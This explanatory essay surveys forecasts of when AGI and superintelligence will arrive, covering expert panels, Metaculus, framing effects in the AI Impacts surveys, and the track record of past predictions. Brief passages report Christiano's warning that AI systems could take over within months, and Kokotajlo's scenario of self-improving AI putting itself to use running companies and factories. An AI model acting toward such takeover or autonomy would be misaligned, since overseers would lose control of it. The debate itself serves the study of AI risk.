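When a survey recruits new respondents each time, it is hard to tell whether its results changed because people changed their minds or because the sample was different. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to deal with this problem by sending a standing panel monthly surveys on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Its specialists include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. According to the institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI, or why they believe it.

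The institute surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their forecasts. Of the 264 specialists and superforecasters who twice forecast how important AI would be by 2040, about three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer on the ten-level scale. Another 15 percent moved up by more than one level, and 11 percent moved down by more than one, even though the average rose during that period.

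The eighth round of LEAP, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that drafted contracts better than 90 percent of lawyers but was a mediocre architect would not qualify.

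Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance, as did the superforecasters. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Both medians leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel would not agree in time, so the experts' overall estimate reaches 50 percent later than 2050.

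A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a harder target than the 90th percentile, and "the vast majority" of tasks is vaguer than 90 percent of them in every occupation. Both versions describe a system well above the ordinary worker but short of superintelligence.

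The panel's other answers help explain the late date. The experts' median date for AI doing eight-hour software tasks, a programmer's daily work, was 2030, about 20 years before their date for AI meeting the AGI definition. They evidently doubted that success on software tests would soon carry over to every kind of office job, or that it would do so at an acceptable price.

Some of the experts also seem to have expected AI to have an enormous effect even if it failed the test for AGI. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance that AI would be as important as agriculture by 2040 and a further 11 percent chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans, for a total of 35 percent. Their median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance (25 percent of 80 percent) that the panel would agree on AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the 35 percent is a mean and the 20 percent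 comes from medians.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises an earlier LEAP question about the state of AI in 2030. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of that year, and then presented the answers as probabilities. Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. But a panellist could be certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" and also be certain that those colleagues would be wrong.

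The AGI question avoids this mistake because panellists directly estimate the chance that a majority will agree. They must still predict their colleagues' views as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045.

### Metaculus and other forecasters

Metaculus users forecast general AI using a more concrete test, which doesn't depend on whether people agree to call the system AGI. For the site's question to resolve, a single system must be able to hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on a broad exam of academic knowledge, and solve nearly all of a set of interview-style programming problems.

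According to 80,000 Hours, the users' combined forecast as of February 2026, based on nearly 2,000 responses, gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. In 2020, the median forecast had put AGI 50 years away. But over the year before February 2026, both dates moved two years later.

The Metaculus median is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, even though LEAP's definition doesn't require robotics. Other differences between the definitions must explain part of the gap. Metaculus requires AI to pass four set tests, which is easier than beating strong professionals in every office occupation, as LEAP requires. A panel may also take years to agree that AI has met LEAP's standard. Some of the gap probably comes from who is forecasting. Anyone can join Metaculus and choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours thinks those who answer the AGI question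 are unusually interested in AI.

Two other groups used the same definition as Metaculus, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with records in political forecasting gave a median probability of 25 percent that AI would meet that definition by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had spent much more time on AI, gave about 28 percent by 2030.

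ChatGPT explains some of this difference, since the superforecasters answered before its release, and Samotsvety had also given later dates in 2022. But Samotsvety's members had also studied AI more closely, and 80,000 Hours warns that people who do so tend to be those who already thought AI was important. Either their knowledge or this selection could have led to earlier dates, and the dates alone cannot show which mattered more. LEAP's superforecasters provide a little more evidence, since they answered more than three years after ChatGPT's release and still gave 2047, although for a harder milestone.

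By January 2025, the heads of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. They are the group most strongly selected for expecting AGI, since people who doubted it would be unlikely to have founded such companies. They also have an interest in predicting it, because the prospect of AGI helps them raise money. However, they see new models before anyone else does. 80,000 Hours judges that they have been too optimistic in the past but more accurate than most about recent progress, and guesses that their current predictions are off by perhaps only a few years.

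### Positions in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several people who follow AI closely announced earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected many of these announcements and described them as responses to a new report from the evaluator METR. They included an update from the AI Futures Project and predictions by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also included a section on sceptics and said there were many of them.

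Christiano set out the most urgent view in three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, predicting very rapid progress very soon and saying that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. This was a warning about what might happen, not an estimate of the year by which superintelligence is more likely than not. Christiano wanted developers to pause until they had much better security and much better ways to make AI do what people intend.

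Daniel Kokotajlo, who also once worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, has argued for early dates for longer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to superhuman AI based on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Kokotajlo's main reason is a feedback loop. Once AI can do most of the work of AI research, it can help build a better version of itself, which does the next round of research faster. On this view, building a good enough automated researcher is the slow part, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

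Patel had resisted the same argument but came to accept it. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. By contrast, the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave AI only a 5 percent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10 percent by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours.

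Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which AI builds better AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median year for full automation was 2040. For 2027, Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. By Patel's account, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, though that may be the year Kokotajlo thought most likely rather than a median.

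Erdil has argued in earlier work that AI research needs computing power to test ideas as well as the ideas themselves, and that a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. If experiments are the main constraint, adding more or cleverer researchers speeds up progress much less than Kokotajlo expects. Erdil also doubts that AI that is good at research would quickly become good at all other jobs.

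This disagreement matters for Patel's comparison with mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, and a computer can often do the checking. Someone with a new idea for training AI may have to train a large model to see whether it works. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can reason about hard problems, but weaker evidence that it can speed up research that involves long waits for results. The analogy would be stronger if AI researchers could test most ideas on small models and trust the results to hold for large ones.

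The two debaters disagree less than their headline dates of 2027 and 2040 suggest, and those dates refer to different milestones. Erdil gives a substantial 20 percent chance that AI will surpass any human expert within about two years. Patel reports that they did not see a huge difference between their probabilities, and that they agreed society needs a serious plan in either case.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the debate's picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but still count as "normal" in their sense. They expect AI to take decades to have much effect, mainly because new methods must first be turned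 into useful products, and people and organisations must then change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with AI's effects on the economy and society, so their view is compatible with very fast progress in laboratories. They disagree with Kokotajlo about whether a highly capable system would remain an ordinary tool that depends on people to adopt it. In Kokotajlo's account, the system would put itself to use by designing products, running companies and building factories. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI and that tests, regulation and the difficulty of real-world work would hold it back.

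None of these people represents AI researchers in general. Kokotajlo, Christiano and Erdil have made the future of AI a large part of their work, Patel interviews people who have done the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor were already well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI when they wrote their essay. Mowshowitz's list also favours people whose forecasts have changed, because people are less likely to announce that a forecast has stayed the same. The researchers AI Impacts surveys are a more representative sample of the field, but most of them had given the subject much less thought, and its latest survey is from 2024.

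## Why does rewording the question move the answer by decades?

The dates in the last section depend heavily on how researchers phrased their questions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers asked for a year put an even chance of HLMI about half as far away as those asked for a probability. Respondents asked about all occupations instead of all tasks gave dates almost 70 years later. These are framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by a question's phrasing rather than its meaning.

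### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting the survey's respondents into two halves. One half answered fixed-probability questions, which ask for years, and the other answered fixed-year questions, which ask for probabilities. Each person kept the same form throughout. Because the split was random, the two halves should have held similar views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the form itself.

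The longest period in the fixed-year questions about HLMI was 40 years instead of the usual 50. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team repeated it to keep the results comparable.

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published on the AI Impacts website. These are the medians for HLMI.

| Fixed-probability question | Median answer | Fixed-year question | Median answer |
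|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The fixed-probability group put an even chance at 2043. The fixed-year group gave only a 30 percent chance by that year and did not reach 50 percent until 2063. Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio after turning the answers into curves, with an even chance 17 years away for one group and 34 for the other.

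The effect also appears with more ordinary milestones. In the fixed-year group, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probability group, about 85 percent of respondents said the chance would reach 50 percent by 2043.

Fixed-year questions produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

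They do not explain the effect, but one possible cause is that the two forms of the question commit people to different things. Someone asked to name the year when HLMI has a 90 percent chance must either accept that it will become almost certain by some date or write "never". Few people want to write "never", and 50 years already feels like a long time. Someone in the fixed-year group can write 50 percent for 40 years ahead without committing to anything about later years.

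Müller and Bostrom's survey and Walsh's both gave experts fixed probabilities and asked only for years. The experts' answers might have implied considerably later dates if they had been asked for probabilities at fixed years instead. Zhang and Dafoe asked the US public that second kind of question and still found an even chance by 2026, so the form of the question does not explain why the public's dates were so early. If the public reacts to the form as AI researchers do, asking for years would have produced even earlier dates.

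### All tasks or all occupations

The survey team also assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents. The published results use answers from 1,714 people about HLMI (all tasks) and 774 about full automation of labour, or FAOL (all occupations). The combined forecast reached a 10 percent chance in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. It reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. That gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

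Since occupations consist of tasks, the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be almost the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, but they suggest several possible reasons.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This can't account for much of the gap. In the fixed-year groups, the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL. Disruption alone would explain that difference only if respondents expected disasters to prevent automation in about 14 of every 15 cases where it would otherwise have happened.

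People may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, though their other answers are evidence against this. Before giving a date for FAOL, they named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in the sciences (77). If they had mainly been thinking of physical work, more of them would probably have named plumbers or electricians.

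Alternatively, people may have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and given the date by which they expected employers to have replaced everyone. The phrase "full automation of labour" may have encouraged this, because it sounds like a description of an economy rather than of what machines can do.

The order of the questions may matter most. The FAOL respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then did the same for an especially difficult job of their own choosing. They could hardly then give an earlier date for the automation of all occupations than for that job. The HLMI respondents had no such list and may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one. Researchers could test this by giving some people the FAOL question without the questions that lead up to it.

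Whether the researchers were inconsistent depends on which of these reasons is right. If they took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, they were answering a different question, and both dates could be sensible. If they read the definitions as written, 2047 and 2116 cannot both be good estimates. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable".

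A third question in the same survey asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked for dates directly, and much sooner than the 93 they gave for FAOL. But each person judged only one area, and machines can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level.

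Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

### From three answers to one date

The survey's headline year, 2047, comes from a two-step calculation, and each step involves choices. It could be the headline even if no respondent gave that year as an answer.

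Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a full curve using a gamma distribution, a standard formula for a lopsided curve with a long right-hand tail. The formula has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's answers but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The fitting method counted this as a miss of ten percentage points, no worse than fitting 60 percent to an answer of 50, even though the odds had changed from nine to one to several thousand to one.

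Adamczewski estimates that more than 15 percent of the curves fitted very badly, but replacing all the curves with more flexible ones that pass through every answer hardly changed the combined forecast.

The second step, combining the curves, matters much more. Suppose there are only two respondents. Ada gives HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and Ben gives it a 50 percent chance by 2235. The average of those two years is 2135. If we instead average their probabilities for each year, we get 47 percent by 2050 and about 55 percent by 2075, so the combined forecast passes 50 percent around 2060, 75 years earlier.

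AI Impacts averages the probabilities. If it averaged the years, a few extreme answers would dominate the result, especially as the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. In the fixed-probability answers about FAOL, the median time to a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Eight "never" answers in every thousand would be enough to produce a mean that large.

Researchers can also take the median of the probabilities. With two people the median is the same as the mean, so the table includes a third person, Chloe.

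| By the end of | Ada | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 1% | 9% | 20% | 9% |
| 2050 | 90% | 4% | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| 2075 | 98% | 11% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 2100 | 99% | 21% | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 2150 | 99% | 36% | 93% | 76% | 93% |

Chloe's forecast is always the middle one, so it is the median. The mean reaches 50 percent in 2070 and the median in 2075, but they differ much more elsewhere. The mean gives a 20 percent chance by 2035, mostly because of Ada's forecast, and leaves 24 percent for after 2150, mostly because of Ben's. The mean takes about 110 years to rise from 20 to 75 percent, while the median takes 50.

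For every milestone in the comparison, Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, which always makes the forecast look more confident. This happens because the median ignores how far outlying forecasters are from everyone else, which helps if they are careless but loses information if they know something the others don't.

Some forecasters recommend averaging forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the appropriate root. For forecasts of 1 and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric method gives about 3.2. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1 percent, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5 percent, but the geometric method gives 1 percent. Adamczewski could not apply it to the survey because many respondents had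 answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer overrides everyone else's.

### A combined forecast and the disagreement behind it

Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight and take the median. The table compares this approach with the original method. The table's date for occupations under the original method is slightly earlier than the published 2116.

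| Analysis | 20 percent by | 50 percent by | 80 percent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2073 date falls between the two older dates because it combines the answers to both questions. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling them is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The practical argument for pooling is that people will remember a single number anyway, and if there are two, they can pick the one that suits them. But a reader who sees only the pooled forecast won't know that a change of wording moved the answer by more than 60 years.

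Respondents also disagreed much more than the range from 2048 to 2103 suggests. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent, and by 2103 anywhere from 25 to 100 percent. Some of this spread comes from combining answers to differently worded questions.

On the occupations question alone, forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero or near certainty, so an average of around 50 percent matches almost nobody's view. The narrow band around the combined curve in the original papers' graphs shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole graph.

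The researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44 percent said "not much" and 10 percent said "a lot".

LEAP's specialists also differ widely. Across all the questions in LEAP's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes roughly half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, and a median year doesn't show either.

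Adamczewski therefore advises against reducing the survey to the year by which full automation has a 50 percent chance. A short summary should give at least two points on the curve, for example that researchers think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20 percent) but probable by 2103 (80 percent). Rounding these years to 2050 and 2100 loses no useful information.

### The LEAP dispute

The wording of the LEAP question about the state of AI in 2030 raised a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute had published a forecast that 23 percent of the panel would vote for "rapid progress" as if it were the probability of rapid progress.

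Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. In December, titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that the report had confused three quantities. The report's main text gave the chance that progress would be rapid, while a footnote described the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. The panellists had actually estimated the share of the panel that would choose "rapid".

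The probability of rapid progress can differ from the probability that a panel will call progress rapid, even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a panellist believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The panellist also believes the panel has a 90 percent chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20 percent chance of calling progress rapid if it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent.

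The best estimate of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose the same panellist expects 85 percent of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 20 percent if it hasn't. The institute scores by squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily, so the best estimate is 35 percent, the average of the two shares weighted by how likely each case is. If it scored by the size of the miss, the best estimate would be 20 percent, the share in the more likely case.

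The published figure could be very misleading. By the same arithmetic, a panellist who had those expectations about colleagues and answered 23 percent under squared-error scoring would personally give rapid progress only about a 5 percent chance.

Few panellists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. It is impossible to tell from the answers who did the arithmetic, but if most panellists simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report may have been close to the truth by accident.

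Bouchard raised two further objections. The slowest of the three scenarios already described substantial progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, which may have led people to treat that much progress as a minimum. The institute had also left out the words "best matching" when it reported the result, even though someone who expected less progress than any scenario described would still have had to choose "slow" as the closest.

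The institute agreed to restore the missing words, but defended its decision to ask what the panel would say. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score each forecast against them. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, said that even someone who will always call progress rapid can usefully predict what other experts will say. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence.

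titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the whole report, which covered 18 questions, but thought this question important because few of the others dealt with AI progress in general. On Karger's point about stubborn people, titotal replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecast of a 50 percent chance that the panel will say "rapid" could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggested asking people for their own probability first and for a forecast of the panel's verdict separately. The first answer would show what they believe, and the institute could score the second.

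The institute corrected the report in early December to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

### Percentages or odds

Wording can change a probability far more than it changes a date. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5 percent, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike as examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Readers who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the report, disagreed about the cause. One suspected that the examples had led people to give tiny numbers. Another blamed the format, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries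 and other long shots. The comparison changed both at once, so it cannot show which was responsible. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and training in numbers may make them less susceptible to such effects, but their survey did not test this.

### What survives rewording

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier under both wordings, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. The fixed-year group in 2023 gave a later date for HLMI than the other group did, but it was still earlier than the combined forecast of 2022. The size of the shift is much less certain. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date moved earlier by an average of only one year. Between 2016 and 2022, the wording affected even the direction of change, as the date for all tasks moved one year earlier while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later.

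Comparisons between groups that answered the same question are probably more reliable than the dates themselves, because the wording is likely to push both groups' answers in the same direction. Researchers with first degrees in Asia, for example, gave earlier HLMI dates in all three surveys. Walsh also compared groups that answered the same question, and found that non-experts expected HLMI earlier than experts did.

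A statement such as "researchers see at least a 10 percent chance by 2037" holds whether the question is about tasks or occupations, because both combined forecasts have reached 10 percent by then. But it depends on using the mean, and the 10 percent comes largely from a minority who think full automation is likely. The median person in the fixed-year group gave full automation of occupations only a 2 percent chance by 2043.

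The AI Impacts surveys also asked how soon after HLMI there would be AI vastly better than humans in all professions, which is close to a question about superintelligence. The median chance within two years was 10 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The median chance within 30 years was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the two later surveys, both below Müller and Bostrom's figure.

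These answers are given in years after HLMI arrives, so converting them to calendar dates means adding them to one of the disputed arrival dates. A 60 percent chance within 30 years means a 60 percent chance by 2077 if HLMI arrives in 2047, but by 2146 if it arrives in 2116.

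## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked, and they were wrong in both directions. The best-known predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were too early, often by decades. More recently, forecasting groups asked specialists and superforecasters how well AI would do on particular tests, and most expected slower progress than occurred.

The early failures partly reflect which predictions can be checked so far. A prediction of human-level AI by 1980 was proved wrong when 1980 ended, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2150 is too late until human-level AI arrives. Until then, the only predictions proved wrong will be those that were too early, even if forecasters as a group have predicted dates that are too late.

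### Early predictions in their original wording

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the reigning champion, in 1997. Simon made a more famous prediction in 1960, that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources, points out that people usually quote this line without its context. Simon was discussing which jobs would remain, and he expected humans to keep an economic advantage in rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem-solving. A machine may be able to do a job but do it worse than a person or at greater cost, so Simon was predicting something less than HLMI in the strict sense. Even this weaker prediction failed,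 because the machines of 1980 could not do most human work at any price.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which would mean by about 1997.

The quotation most often used against Minsky is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". The same article gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and said a Stanford robot could explore the moon alone, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Muehlhauser cannot be sure what Minsky believed in 1970, but the quotation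 is poor evidence of it. Keenable's online list *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* still includes it as a failed forecast.

The mathematician I. J. Good made forecasts closer to the subject of superintelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would start to tackle the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved 16 years later in the eight years since 1962. He was right to state ranges, but they were much too narrow.

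Many of Good's contemporaries were less hopeful. In 1972 Donald Michie asked more than sixty British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median estimate of 50 years was longer than in almost any later survey. But the questionnaire had only about five options, so some people who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

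Fifty years after 1972 was 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By most definitions, AI had not reached adult human level by then, but Michie's respondents came much closer than Simon or Good. Grace also observes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers, which helps explain why people remember the early field for its boldest members.

### Hinton on radiologists, Musk on the end of 2025

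Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Many accounts end the quotation there, but the longer transcript in MRIquestions' *Is the Singularity Near* continues with "It might be ten years". Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected, and distinguishes Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice to stop training radiologists.

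The advice was bad. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55 percent between 2016 and 2025, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the average radiologist's salary in 2025 as $571,000. But staff numbers and pay don't measure whether software reads scans better than doctors do. Hospitals may need more radiologists even as the software improves, because radiologists do other work and doctors may order more scans.

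AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that his remark about radiologists had been too broad. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Calling the prediction "obvious" was also a mistake, because a forecast with a five-year limit, a ten-year alternative and no stated probability deserved less confidence.

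In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The headline *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) leaves out both "my guess" and "probably". In the same interview Musk also gave a looser answer, "probably next year, within two years" (KSL, *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*), which extends the deadline to April 2026.

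Musk didn't say how he would test whether AI was "smarter", but his prediction was wrong by any ordinary meaning of the word. On 20 April 2026, the best METR time horizon at 80 percent success was still only an hour and a half, whereas many programmers can reliably do a job that takes all day.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

These examples are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how good predictions are in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger collection, 257 statements about the future of AI published since 1950 and gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor assigned a 50 percent chance.

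Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test a popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. They rejected the idea because only 12 of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts has also concluded that the effect is probably not substantial.

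Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions, non-expert predictions and past failed predictions were indistinguishable from one another.

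Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column when they compared experts with non-experts. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of an argument or model, not whether the predictor was an expert. Both groups included Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the predictor's background.

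| Predictors | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts differed widely. People working on AGI gave early dates, much as futurists did, while half of the outsiders' dates were more than 75 years away. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and we can't tell from the table which group was right.

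The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. AI Impacts objects in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is different from comparing old predictions with new ones. A forecast made in 2005 for the year 2030 could not have failed by 2012, however poorly reasoned it was.

The clustering of AI forecasts around twenty years ahead may partly reflect agreement among people asked at about the same time. According to Muehlhauser, about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in a graph of such predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If many of Kruel's interviewees said "twenty years", they were agreeing on roughly 2032. The joke that AI is always twenty years away applies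 only if people in 1960, 1985 and 2010 all say twenty years, since at most one of those groups can be right. The latest group might be right. Forecasts of 16 to 25 years made in 2011 or 2012 give dates between 2027 and 2037, a range that includes 2033, the Metaculus median for general AI in February 2026.

Armstrong and Sotala also make a theoretical argument that does not depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expertise shows that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI have neither advantage.

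### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters do get feedback on narrower questions, such as how AI will score on a given test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from several fields spent four months on 172 questions. The results of 38 questions are now known. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI. The domain experts are those who answered questions in their own field.

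| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

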